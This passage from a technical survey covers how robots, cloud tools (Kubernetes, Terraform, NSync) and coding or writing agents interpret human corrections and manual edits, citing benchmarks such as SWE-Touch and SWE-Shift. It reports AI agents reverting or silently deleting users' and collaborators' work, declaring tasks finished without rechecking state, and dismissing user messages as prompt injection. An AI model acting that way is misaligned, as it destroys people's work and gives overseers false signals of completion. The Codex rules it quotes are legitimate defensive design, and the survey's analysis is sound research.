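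Models trained on language and images can supply concepts that nobody listed, using a spoken correction or the explanation that comes with a takeover, but the person's correction still matters. Bahety and colleagues tested a method that wrote its reward from the task description alone, and it did not steer the robot well enough to prevent failures such as collisions.

A model that can suggest a reason for almost any correction will rarely return none. This is an extreme version of the problem with long feature lists. Bahety and colleagues guard against it by testing each proposed cost against the recorded correction and having the model revise any that fail. But if a cost still fails after the last allowed revision, the system keeps that version. That failure would be a good reason to ask the person again, much as a low β̂ is for the earlier robot.

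### A missing feature, a clumsy push or a bump

An unexplained push may mean that a feature is missing, that the person pushed clumsily for a reason the robot knows about, or that they knocked the arm by accident. The robot should learn a new feature if one is missing, wait for more evidence if the push was clumsy, and ignore an accidental knock. A low β̂ is compatible with all three. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

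The studies did not test accidents, because all the participants corrected the robot on purpose. The formula suggests that the robot would mistake some accidents for deliberate corrections. If someone's elbow lands squarely on top of the robot's arm, it lowers the cup with almost no wasted effort, so β̂ is high and the robot learns that the cup should stay low. The robot therefore needs to determine whether a contact was intended before it estimates what the contact meant.

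Robot safety researchers have worked on that question separately. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) uses neural networks to classify contacts as intentional or accidental. The robot yields to intentional contacts and moves away from accidental ones. Other methods distinguish the two by the frequencies in the contact signal, since a knock is usually more abrupt than a guiding hand. It also helps to know whether the robot touched a person or an object, because only a person can be correcting it. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) tries to make this distinction using the robot's internal sensors. It describes working out what the person intended as an optional step after an intentional contact.

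These classifiers also make mistakes. *Quantifying Uncertainties of Contact Classifications in a Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (Mohammad, Muscheid et al., 2023) studies two kinds of accidental contact, collisions and clamping, where the wrong reaction can make the situation more dangerous. The robot estimates how reliable each classification is and, if it is unreliable, switches to a zero-g mode, in which the arm behaves as if it were weightless. This would be a useful fallback for unexplained corrections too, because the arm would stay roughly where the person put it instead of resuming its old path and undoing the correction before anyone has found out what it was for.

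Contact classification can rule out a bump, but telling a clumsy push from a missing feature takes more than one example. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, although the robot's feature rewarded lowering it immediately. A single demonstration left the robot unsure what the person wanted, but all 12 together led it to the right goal with fairly high confidence. For the demonstrations about keeping away from the person's body, where the robot had no suitable feature, combining all 12 lowered its confidence further.

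A single user would have to supply that repetition by continuing to push. Li and colleagues showed that even well-meant pushes can look wrong until the next one arrives, so the robot has some reason to wait. But if it returns to its old path while it waits, the person may give up after one or two attempts, and to the robot this looks the same as a bump that nobody repeated.

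## Cloud systems that undo manual changes or write them back

A robot arm stores its goal as a list of weights that the person pushing it can't see. In cloud computing, where companies run their programs on rented servers, the goal is often a text file that the whole team can read and edit. The file describes the desired state, such as which servers should exist, how large they should be and who may connect to them. Software compares the file with the real servers and changes whatever doesn't match.

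The file can express almost any change a person could make to a server by hand, so few corrections fail for lack of a suitable feature. But the software still has to treat a manual change as either a correction or a disturbance, and the main tools undo it by default.

### Deleting a copy or changing the number of copies

Kubernetes is open-source software that keeps programs running across a group of machines. A field called the spec holds an object's desired state, and programs called controllers move the actual state towards it. The *Controllers* page of the official documentation compares this design to a thermostat.

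Suppose the spec for a company's website sets the number of running copies to three, and an engineer deletes one to save money. The controller detects only two copies and starts another. If the engineer deletes that one, the controller replaces it too. If the engineer instead changes the number in the spec to two, the controller removes a copy itself and keeps two running from then on.

The controller responds to the number of copies, so a deliberate deletion has the same effect as a crash. This is useful because Kubernetes' designers expected parts of a system to fail all the time and wanted controllers to repair the failures automatically. If a controller lowered its target by one each time a copy went missing, three crashes would take the website offline.

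### An emergency fix that lasts until the next run

Terraform applies the same principle to servers, networks and databases rented from a cloud provider. Engineers write the desired state in configuration files. The command `terraform plan` lists the changes needed to make the real infrastructure match the files, and `terraform apply` carries them out. Terraform also keeps a state file, which records the resources it manages and their last known settings.

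A Kubernetes controller works continuously, whereas Terraform acts only when a person or another program starts a run. Suppose a website slows down because its server is too small. The engineer on call switches to a larger server in the provider's web console, and the site recovers, but the Terraform configuration still specifies the old size. Nine days later, a colleague adds a label to a different server and starts a run. The plan includes shrinking the website's server, and if the colleague approves it without noticing, the site slows down again.

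An engineer who makes a manual correction during an emergency may not notice when Terraform undoes it, whereas someone who pushes a robot arm feels it spring back. The engineer may be away at the time, and the colleague who approves the run may never have heard about the emergency.

Engineers call this mismatch between the configuration and the real infrastructure "drift". Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, drew on interviews with a major cloud provider to explain why engineers make changes by hand. Manual changes are faster in an emergency. When engineers tune performance, they try many settings, and editing and deploying the configuration for each trial would be slow. When they debug a live system, they switch on extra logging or build temporary dashboards. Drift occurs when nobody copies the changes into the configuration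 afterwards.

### Four responses to drift

Terraform's official documentation describes four ways to respond. For the website's server, they would work out as follows:

| Response | What someone changes | Server size after the next ordinary run | Server size if Terraform later replaces the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert the change | Nothing | Small | Small |
| Exempt the size | A rule in the configuration | Large | Small |
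| Accept the change into the state file only | The state file | Small | Small |
| Write the change into the configuration | The size in the configuration | Large | Large |

Sometimes the team should revert a manual change. HashiCorp's Terraform tutorial *Use health assessments to detect infrastructure drift* describes a server that administrators must go through to connect to a network. Its configuration accepts connections only from addresses beginning with 192.80. The reader edits the rule by hand so that it accepts connections from any address on the internet. HashiCorp then tells the reader to start a Terraform run to undo the edit.

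Terraform would report an enlarged server the same way as this opened entrance. The assessment runs about once a day, lists the differences, and leaves the decision to a person. HashiCorp's *Health* likewise tells teams to overwrite changes they don't want and add the ones they want to the configuration.

HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* describes a rule called `ignore_changes`, which exempts a setting. In its example, Terraform leaves a server's tags alone so that another program can manage them. If the team exempts the size of the website's server, the emergency fix survives. In the terms of the heated room, this sets the gain to zero for one setting. Terraform no longer reverses changes to the size, whoever makes them, but it also ignores changes to the size in the configuration. It uses the configured size only when it creates a server, so a replacement would be small again.

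The third response is a refresh-only run, which only updates the state file to match the real infrastructure. This corrects Terraform's record of the world state but leaves the goal unchanged. HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* points out that the next ordinary run would still try to undo the manual change.

Terraform's state file, its record of the infrastructure it manages, can also end up wrong. HashiCorp's *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state* has the reader set the wrong geographical region, so Terraform looks for a server in a region where it never existed and reports that someone deleted it. Accepting this report would remove the running server from the state file. Because the configuration still includes that server, the next ordinary run would create a second one, while the first kept running outside Terraform's control.

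Only the fourth response, write-back, makes the new value part of the goal, and it may take more than copying the current settings. In *Manage resource drift*, a server starts with a set of network rules that allows administrators to log in remotely. The reader manually creates a second set that allows web traffic and attaches it to the server, but the command that attaches it also detaches the first set. Copying the resulting settings into the configuration would permanently block remote logins. The tutorial puts both sets into the configuration, so the next run keeps the web traffic and restores the logins. The command had an unwanted side effect, like a push that lowers a cup but also tilts it, so a person had to decide which changes to keep.

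### Recording who set each value

Exempting a setting in Terraform lets anyone change it. Kubernetes has a more precise mechanism, field ownership, which records who manages each value. LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) explains that many tools can write to the same Kubernetes object, including autoscalers, which adjust the number of copies to match traffic. Without ownership, one tool can silently overwrite a value another has set.

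Under Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, whoever submits settings must supply a name, and Kubernetes records which name manages which field. If a submission would change a field that someone else manages, Kubernetes rejects it unless the sender forces the change. If two managers submit the same value, they share the field, and a conflict occurs if either later tries to change it. Either can stop sharing the field by leaving it out of its next submission.

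For example, an autoscaler might raise the website from three copies to eight during a sale. An engineer then submits an old file that still specifies three. Kubernetes reports a conflict instead of removing five copies. The engineer can force the number down to three, or delete the number from the file and leave it to the autoscaler.

Ownership applies to individual fields, so managers can share an object without sharing all its settings. Strimzi (2026), a project for running the Kafka messaging system on Kubernetes, shows its own software managing one annotation on an object while another program adds a second. According to Kubernetes (2020), the system also records quick manual edits by comparing every update with the previous version and noting which fields changed and when.

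The record shows whose value is in force, but not whether the value is good or how long the person meant it to last. Senders also choose their own names, so a name is weak evidence of authority. In Strimzi's example, the second program's name is set by a command-line option. The rules also cover only edits to fields. If an engineer deletes a running copy, they haven't edited the number of copies, so no conflict arises and the controller replaces the copy as usual.

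### Turning manual changes into configuration

Yang and colleagues built NSync, which writes manual changes back automatically. It relies on the cloud provider's log of API calls. Every change reaches the provider as an API call, whichever tool the engineer used, so the log also covers resources created outside Terraform, which Terraform itself can't detect.

Most of the log is irrelevant. In the smallest project that Yang and colleagues tested, a log contained 183 calls on average, and only about 10 of them changed anything. In the largest, about 8 of 3,736 did. NSync discards calls that only look something up, keeps only the successful attempt when a call was repeated, and removes details such as timestamps.

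A language model then classifies each remaining call as a creation, deletion, update, attachment or detachment, and records which resource it affected. Call names can be misleading. `CreateTags` counts as an update because it adds labels to an existing resource, while `RunInstances` counts as a creation because it creates a new server. If the engineer in the emergency stopped the server, changed its size and started it again, the log would contain three updates to the same server.

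NSync groups the labelled calls by resource and reduces them to the changes that lasted. If someone attached a disk, detached it and attached it again, NSync keeps one attachment. For a new resource, NSync keeps the creation and drops the later updates, because it can look up the final settings afterwards.

A language model agent uses this summary to draft a patch, a set of edits to the configuration. For the emergency fix, the patch would replace the old server size with the new one. The agent can also consult notes from earlier successful repairs in the same project.

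Applying the patch to test it would alter live servers, so the agent relies on two read-only tools. One lists the resources that still differ from the patched configuration and shows where the configuration defines them. The other makes the agent review and justify all its edits so far. The agent then revises the patch and checks it again.

Yang and colleagues wrote the first tool because `terraform plan` was poorly suited to the task. Its output is long, and because it treats the configuration as correct, it lists the steps for undoing the manual change. A general-purpose agent that relied on it sometimes concluded that it should fix the drift by applying the old configuration. When the researchers removed their tool from NSync in one project, the success rate fell from 0.98 to 0.60.

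### How well the patches matched

To score the patches, Yang and colleagues needed drift with a known correct fix. They took descriptions of common maintenance tasks published by Amazon's cloud business, added some of their own, and had a language model write each one as a changed configuration. They deployed the changed version from a separate workspace, which left the original configuration out of date. This produced 372 scenarios across five public Terraform projects with between 47 and 1,930 resources each. NSync received the original configuration and the log. A patch counted as correct if terraform plan, comparing it with the known result, proposed nothing except registering resources created outside Terraform.

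The researchers ran every scenario three times. Pass@3 is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the three attempts was correct, and pass@1 is the share of all attempts that were correct. NSync scored 0.97 on pass@3 and 0.80 on pass@1, while a general-purpose agent using the same language model scored 0.71 and 0.49.

Pass@1 is the better guide for everyday use, because a team that receives three different patches has no reference answer to check them against. By that measure, about one patch in five was wrong. The scores also include 127 scenarios in which the researchers had rolled the change back, so the right response was to leave the configuration alone. These scenarios test whether a system wrongly records a change that someone has already undone, but a program that never edited anything would have passed all of them and scored 0.34 overall.

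The language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from early 2025, and newer models would probably write more accurate patches. But the main limitation is part of the design, so a better model would not remove it.

### When every change counts as wanted

NSync treats every lasting change it detects as belonging in the configuration. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some changes should be reverted instead, but leave the problem of identifying them to future work.

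Their scoring relies on the same assumption. One scenario removes authentication from part of a live cricket-score service, so anyone can use its notification system. Another deletes a network's firewall rules. A patch passes only if it writes these changes into the configuration. This is a reasonable way to test accurate recording, but a high score is not evidence that the team would want the resulting configuration.

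Suppose an intruder steals an engineer's password for the web console and opens the entrance server to the whole internet. Under ordinary Terraform, the daily assessment reports the change, and the next approved run closes the entrance even if nobody has worked out what happened. If an automatic system first writes the change into the configuration, the next run leaves the entrance open. The assessment reports nothing, because the configuration and the real rule now match. Any new network built from the same files has the same opening. If a security engineer later closes the entrance by hand, that correction counts as drift, and an ordinary run would open the entrance again.

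Honest mistakes can become permanent in the same way. In another scenario, someone deletes a database table that an application still uses. Terraform would normally recreate the table on its next run, though without the data. After write-back, the configuration no longer includes the table, so Terraform does not recreate it.

Many teams require a colleague to review each configuration edit before it is made, which makes the reviewed file a designated channel. Automatic write-back lets anyone who can change a server bypass that review. A team could still review NSync's patches, since they are ordinary edits to the files. But a patch that opens up access looks the same whether it came from an intruder or from an engineer who needed to get in during an outage, so the reviewer needs to know where the change came from.

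The log may contain some of that information, but NSync doesn't use it. Yang and colleagues class details of the user's account as noise, and NSync's first step removes the timestamps. This makes sense for working out what changed. But to judge whether the team wanted the change, it would help to know whether it came from the engineer on call during a known outage or from an unfamiliar account when there was no outage. Even with those details, an intruder using the engineer's stolen password would look like the engineer.

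Engineers also make deliberate changes that they don't intend to keep. NSync treats a change as lasting if it is still in place when the log ends. An engineer might build a dashboard on Monday to investigate a fault and plan to delete it on Wednesday. If NSync reads the log on Tuesday, the dashboard becomes part of the desired state. An ordinary Terraform run after the deletion would then rebuild it.

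At least one commercial product lets a person decide whether to keep a manual change. According to Gomboc's *Drift Reconciliation*, the tool shows the exact edits that would make the configuration match what is running, so a team can keep an emergency fix. It can also show the changes needed to undo the drift if the team doesn't want it.

More recently, researchers have worked on how to tell whether reported drift is real. Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) point out in *RIVA* that agents usually trust the tools they use to inspect a system, so they can't tell a broken tool from a broken server. Their system draws a conclusion about a setting only after checking it in at least two different ways. When the researchers made a monitoring tool return nothing, the system completed 50.0 per cent of its tasks, against 27.3 per cent for an ordinary agent. With working tools, the figures were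 43.8 and 28.0 per cent. The system oddly did better with a broken tool than with working ones, so the averages may be noisy or cover different mixes of tasks.

RIVA doesn't decide which real changes to keep, but automatic write-back would also need a check like this. If a write-back system had acted on the report from the wrong region, it would have removed a running server from the configuration. Terraform destroys anything in its state file but not in its configuration, so once someone corrected the region, the next run would have destroyed the server.

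## Code and drafts edited by a user while an agent works

Terraform can compare a server with a file that specifies its size, but a coding agent has no such file. A coding agent is a language model that reads code, edits it and runs tests to carry out a request, such as fixing a login page. The code is the world state and the request is the goal, but the request covers only a few of the lines the agent might change. If the user rewrites a function while the agent is working, the agent can rarely tell from the request whether to keep the new version. Writing agents have the same problem when someone edits a draft.

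An agent has to notice a user's edits and avoid destroying them by accident. It may also need to learn from them, so that the user doesn't have to make the same edits in the next task.

### Rules for changes the agent did not make

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, receives standing rules in a prompt before the user's request. One version, *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md* (2025), forbids the model to revert existing changes it didn't make unless asked, "since these changes were made by the user". The model should read carefully and work with changes in files it touched recently, and ignore changes in unrelated files. If unexpected changes appear while it is working, it must stop immediately and ask the user how to proceed. It also may not run `git reset --hard` or `git checkout --`, Git commands that can discard unsaved work, without the user's approval.

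OpenAI (2025) published the same rules on its developer website. Its *Codex Prompting Guide* names the open-source Codex repository on GitHub as the best reference implementation and recommends the Codex-Max prompt as a starting point. That prompt, *gpt-5.1-codex-max_prompt.md* (2025), keeps the rule about stopping to ask. A copy of the Codex prompt on Tech Dev Notes, a third-party site, still included the ban on reverting in August 2026.

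Terraform undoes manual changes by default, while Codex keeps them. Both defaults are sensible, given how hard it would be to repair a mistaken reversal. If Terraform shrinks a server that should have stayed large, someone can enlarge it again. But a function that the user has just rewritten may exist nowhere else, so reverting it could destroy an hour's work.

Two Codex rules conflict when an unexpected change appears in an unrelated file. Under one, the model ignores the change, and under the other, it stops. The rules probably mean that the model should ignore changes that were there when it started and ask about those that appear later, but the prompt doesn't make this explicit. In one mode, the model is also not allowed to ask for approval to run a command and must work around any obstacle. If nobody is there to answer questions, stopping to ask leaves the task unfinished, and the prompt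 doesn't specify which rule takes priority.

### When a formatter or another agent made the change

The presumption that the user made every unexplained change is often wrong. For example, a formatter, which standardizes spacing and line breaks, may run automatically whenever a file changes. Suppose an agent returns to a file in which the formatter has altered 40 lines. If the agent presumes that the user altered them, it is right to keep the changes but mistaken about who made them. If it follows the rule about unexpected changes, it interrupts the user over spacing, perhaps after every edit.

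Under the prompt, the model is also expected to run formatters itself, so its own commands cause some of the changes it didn't write. An agent could recognize these by formatting its last version of the file and checking whether the result matches the current file.

Edits by a second agent are harder to handle because they can change what the program does. Suppose one agent is adding a feature while another, asked to speed up the tests, deletes a slow check that the feature needs. Under the Codex presumption, the first agent treats the deletion as the user's decision and builds on it. If both agents follow this presumption, neither reverts the other's mistakes.

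*Agent rules for git* (steipete, 2025) allows an agent to revert a file only if the change is its own or someone explicitly asks. If the agent is unsure about another agent's unfinished work, it must stop and coordinate. The agent doesn't have to guess who made a change, because it only needs to know that an edit isn't its own to leave it alone. It does need to know who made the edit if it treats the edit as an instruction.

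Comparing files with the last snapshot shows an agent what has changed since, but not who changed it. According to OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, a set of developer notes, the coding agent Aider saves its changes to Git after each turn, and Codex creates hidden "ghost commits". Edits in a shared folder that haven't been saved to Git carry no names, unlike fields in Kubernetes, which are each labeled with a manager's name.

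### Edits that conflict with the task

A ban on reverting what a user changes protects mistaken edits as well as good ones. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle mistaken edits. They also found changes attributed to the user in 59.0 per cent of the recorded coding sessions they analysed, so agents often work on files that a user is also editing.

The researchers took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check the fix. For each task, a separate agent wrote a small edit that looked plausible but was wrong and could not solve the task alone. In 150 cases, the researchers confirmed that the correct fix failed when combined with the edit. In 42 others, the correct fix no longer fitted the edited code, and for the remaining 8 they had no usable edit and sent only messages.

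When the tested agent read or changed the relevant code, the program inserted the edit along with a message from a simulated user who believed the edit was right. This happened up to three times per task, and by the third message the user was insisting that the agent stop reverting the edit. Tan and colleagues ran each of nine models three times with these interventions and three times without. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

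| Model | Without edits | With conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 |

The average fell by 7.7 percentage points. On two sets of longer tasks, it fell by 4.9 and 3.4 points, although several models solved almost none of the tasks in one set even without interference.

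Interruption alone doesn't explain the drop. Helpful edits that completed part of the repair changed the average score of seven of the models by only 0.1 points, whereas conflicting edits lowered it by 7.2 points. The messages also had little effect. In a single run with four models, messages without edits changed the results by between −2 and +3 points, while silent edits lowered every model's score by 1 to 9.5 points.

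Tan and colleagues then examined 526 failed runs on tasks that the same model had solved without interference. In 63.3 per cent, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9 per cent, the agent had replaced it with code that was wrong. These proportions varied by model. Claude Opus 4.8 left the conflicting code in place in only 17.2 per cent of its failures, and more often wrote a faulty replacement.

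The researchers conclude from this that agents don't reliably reread code that a user has changed. The audit supports this conclusion only indirectly, because it classified the code that remained and did not count how often agents failed to reread it. Some agents did reread the code, but that helps only if the agent also works out what the new lines do. In one task, Django, a toolkit for building websites, was saving a record to the wrong database. The user's edit added a check that skipped every database except the default one. GLM 5.1 made the correct one-line repair, displayed the file again after the user's second message, and started the tests. It never removed the check, and the task failed.

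Claude Opus 4.8 failed differently in another task, where it mistook the user's messages for a prompt injection attack, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, and said it would ignore them. It then wrote the correct fix but left the user's code in the file, where the program had already inserted three copies of it. The agent had rejected the messages as untrustworthy without checking the edit that came with them.

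In all these tests, the right response was to override the user. An agent that obeyed the Codex rule and kept the edit would have failed. Claude usually removed the edit with `git checkout` or `git stash`, and the Codex prompt restricts the first of these commands. A programmer would probably say that the edit breaks the repair and ask what it was for. An agent would get no credit for this because the benchmark scores only the final code. The results therefore measure how well agents defend a fixed goal, while Tan and colleagues want future agents neither to accept every edit nor to revert edits automatically.

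### Edits that should survive

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, tested how an agent handled changes it was supposed to respect, including edits by users and collaborators, new requirements and revised goals. They paused the agent partway through a task, saved everything, and resumed from that point twice, once with a change and once without. To succeed after the change, the agent had to finish the current task and preserve any work that was still valid.

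All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, succeeded in 67.35 per cent of unchanged continuations and 24.79 per cent of changed ones. Direct edits by the user were not the main difficulty. Kimi-K3 earned credit in 63.5 per cent of those cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 60.8 per cent. To earn credit, a system generally had to succeed both with and without the edit.

No system earned any credit when an agent's information had gone out of date. These cases required the agent to check the current state again before editing or declaring the task finished. In a similar case that the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the current information and edited the code but didn't check again. The original tests passed, but the run failed for that reason and because the edit went beyond its permitted scope. These results are more direct evidence about rereading than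 the SWE-Touch audit, though the zero scores may partly reflect how strict the requirement was.

Tests can also pass when a user's edit has been lost. In one Django task, a collaborator added a function to control how database changes combine. The agent used it at first, then deleted it while fixing the original fault. All 39 original tests passed because nobody had written one for the new function.

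For five of the systems, Huang and colleagues added a notice of the change, then a summary of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps raised the score by 6 to 9 points, to between 11 and 18 per cent. Removing the old conversation produced the largest gain in four of the five systems, which suggests that an agent's record of earlier work can keep it relying on facts that are no longer true.

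### Learning a preference from a rewritten draft

Keeping a user's edit preserves the change in only one piece of work. If a user turns every summary into bullet points, the agent should start writing summaries as bullet points. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called CIPHER. CIPHER writes a short description of what the user seems to prefer and leaves the language model unchanged, whereas a robot arm adjusts the weight on a feature.

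Suppose the agent has summarized a Wikipedia article in paragraphs, and the user turns the summary into a short list. CIPHER measures the edit as the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the agent's version into the user's. If that number exceeds a set tolerance, a language model compares the versions and describes a preference that would explain the edit, such as "brief bullet points". CIPHER stores this description with a list of numbers that represents the article's content.

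When the next document arrives, CIPHER converts it into numbers too and retrieves either the most similar document in its history or the five most similar. If it retrieves five, a language model merges the preferences stored with them into one description. The agent then receives the description as an instruction for the new draft. If the user barely changes that draft, CIPHER stores the same description with the new document.

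Similarity between documents determines where a preference applies. Gao and colleagues tested this with a user simulated by GPT-4, which judged whether a draft satisfied a hidden preference and rewrote it if not. The preference depended on the document's source, which the agent didn't know. Wikipedia summaries, for instance, had to be brief bullet points, and summaries of news articles had to be playful stories for children. Using similarity worked much better than applying a single preference to every document.

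Each run had 200 documents. The total amount of editing, in tokens, was:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference, learned early and applied to everything | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut the editing by about a third for summaries and almost three quarters for emails. Applying one preference to every summary was worse than learning nothing, because a style that suits a children's story has to be edited out of study notes.

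The learned descriptions were often only partly right. For summaries of research papers, the simulated user wanted something like a social media post, with emojis. By the 20th document, CIPHER had learned the preference for emojis but had also inferred one for bullet points, which the user did not have. The false preference was still in the description at the 193rd document. This resembles the pushed arm that learned to tilt the cup. A later edit may fix the draft without removing the false part of the description, especially if retrieval keeps bringing it back.

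People took part only in small tests. Three of them edited 20 drafts from CIPHER and from an agent that knew the true preference, without knowing which agent had written each draft. On average they changed 211 tokens in CIPHER's drafts and 98 in the other agent's. But the researchers had told them which preference to edit by. Their edits and the simulated user's all came from standing preferences, never from a temporary reason such as a meeting in five minutes, so the experiments could not show whether CIPHER would recognize an exception.

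### One shortened email

Suppose an agent drafts a 180-word email to a client, and the user cuts it to 60 words. The same edit could mean that the user wanted a shorter email this time, always wants short emails to this client, or wants all emails to be shorter.

CIPHER would probably store a description such as "short and direct". With no other entries in its history, it would apply that description to the next email regardless of who received it, so at first the edit would work like "always shorter". Once it had more entries, it would apply the description to emails with similar content, which might not be to the same client. Even if the user's reason for the edit held only that afternoon, the description would remain, because CIPHER doesn't delete entries.

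An agent could instead keep a belief over the three meanings and update it with Bayes' rule, as in the robot examples. Say it starts with probabilities of 0.5 for "shorter now", 0.3 for "shorter for this client" and 0.2 for "always shorter". The first edit is equally likely under all three, so it leaves them unchanged. For later emails, assume the user shortens a long draft with a probability of 0.9 where a standing preference applies and 0.2 where none does. These numbers are invented, but they show which evidence matters:

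| What the user does | Shorter now | Shorter for this client | Always shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortens the first email to the client | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Shortens a second email to the client | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Leaves a long email to a colleague as it is | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

The second edit makes it less likely that the first was a one-off, but "shorten emails for this client" is still 1.5 times as likely as "always shorten emails". More edits to emails for the same client would not show which is right. The agent needs to see whether the user also shortens a long draft to someone else. If the agent had already started shortening everything, a draft to a colleague would have been short, and the user might have left it that way because adding text takes effort.

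What the agent should do also depends on how long each kind of mistake takes to fix. If restoring missing text takes the user twice as long as cutting surplus text, the agent should write a short draft only when the chance that the user wants one is above two thirds. For the client, that chance is 0.55 after the first edit and 0.77 after the second. For the colleague, it is still 0.43 after the second. On these figures, the agent should write one more long email to the client, then switch to short ones, and keep writing long ones to the colleague. It could also ask after the first edit whether to keep emails to this client short, which would take the user a few seconds and remove most of the doubt.

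### Telling a one-off from a standing preference

Researchers who followed Gao and colleagues have looked for better evidence than a single edit. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) infers preferences from text the user wrote, and criticizes the simulated user's yes-or-no judgement of each draft as ambiguous. Writing samples aren't influenced by the agent's draft, but they take more effort to produce. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) warns that making people write summaries from scratch would probably worsen their experience.

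Developers can also train the model directly on a user's edits. An edit shows which version the user prefers, provides a text to imitate, and indicates how much work the user had to do to fix the first draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses algorithms that learn from edits, finds that none is always best, and reports that a combination worked best in two domains. A lesson stored in the model is harder for the user to inspect than a written preference such as "short and direct".

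*TellOnce* (2026) turns corrections to coding agents into rules for later tasks. One test drew on 142 cases in which an agent had gone against a correction, taken from about two months of a single user's work. In one case, the user complained that the agent had left debugging files behind "again", which supports a standing rule to clean them up. For the 19 test tasks, the researchers kept only preferences that had caused repeated friction, so the test measured whether agents follow a standing preference after one-off corrections have been excluded.

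Even a real standing preference doesn't apply everywhere. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models that store a user's preferences and then write to third parties, for whom some of those preferences are inappropriate. Models that followed preferences more faithfully also applied them more often where they didn't belong. Neither stronger reasoning nor instructions to be selective fully solved this. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found a gap of about 40 per cent between models and people in judging which of several preferences applied. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, stored preferences for reunions and lively events pulled one answer towards a party.

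*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found that when a prompt told a model to use stored information cautiously, people preferred its answer to one written without that information 43.3 per cent of the time. They did so 38.7 per cent of the time with an ordinary prompt and 34.6 per cent with an aggressive one.

Models can also apply a preference too narrowly. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), they did worse when they had to apply a preference to a new situation where the same reason held. For example, an agent that has learned to keep a client's emails short might still write that client a ten-page report. Making models more or less willing to use stored preferences would therefore reduce one error and increase the other. *PairPref* (2026) tests for both errors by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the situation, so that the model should follow the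 preference in one version but not the other.

Any of these methods will sometimes choose the wrong scope, so the user needs a way to change what the agent has stored. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends that software remember corrections so that people don't have to repeat them, and that people be able to correct a correction. Gao and colleagues note that users could read and edit CIPHER's descriptions. Someone who finds "short and direct" could add "for this client". Without access to the description, they would have to lengthen the next email by hand, and the agent would have to guess again what the edit meant.

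## A Minecraft building assistant that infers its user's goal

An agent that tracks the probability that a client should get short emails uses one part of an assistance game, in which the system bases all its actions on its belief about what the person wants. Researchers have used an assistance game to train an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, the user broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest.

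### The assistance game

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, described an assistant that observes the world and everything the user does, but not the user's goal. The hidden goal might be the dish someone is cooking or the folder where they want to save a file. Fern and colleagues treated the user as part of the environment, with habits that the assistant has to know or learn. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the user a second player who can adapt to the machine. Their game has these parts:

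- a set of world states s;
- a set of actions for the human, a_H, and another for the machine, a_R;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a shared reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), in which θ stands for what the human wants;
- starting probabilities for s and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

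Only the human knows θ. At each step both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The machine holds a belief b(θ) and updates it after each human action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two players can play optimally using only the current state and this belief (plus θ, in the human's case), so the machine needs no other record of what the human has done.

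θ stays fixed throughout the game. The machine always tries to score well by the human's reward function, and its belief about that function determines what it works towards at any moment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. It should learn that this person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

### One broken block

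*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) turns house-building in Minecraft into an assistance game. The user sees a blueprint of the house, θ, as a transparent overlay, but the assistant doesn't. Both players gain 1 point when either of them places or breaks a block that brings the building a step closer to the blueprint, and both lose 1 point when the change takes it a step further away.

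The case of the high walls can be worked through with three candidate heights and invented probabilities. Suppose the assistant has built the walls five blocks high, and the user breaks one block in the fifth row.

| Correct height | Belief before | Probability of this break | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 4 blocks | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 5 blocks | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

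The break is most probable if the intended height is four, because then every surplus block is in the fifth row. If the intended height is three, the user could just as easily have started with the fourth row. If it is five, the user could only have broken the block by mistake.

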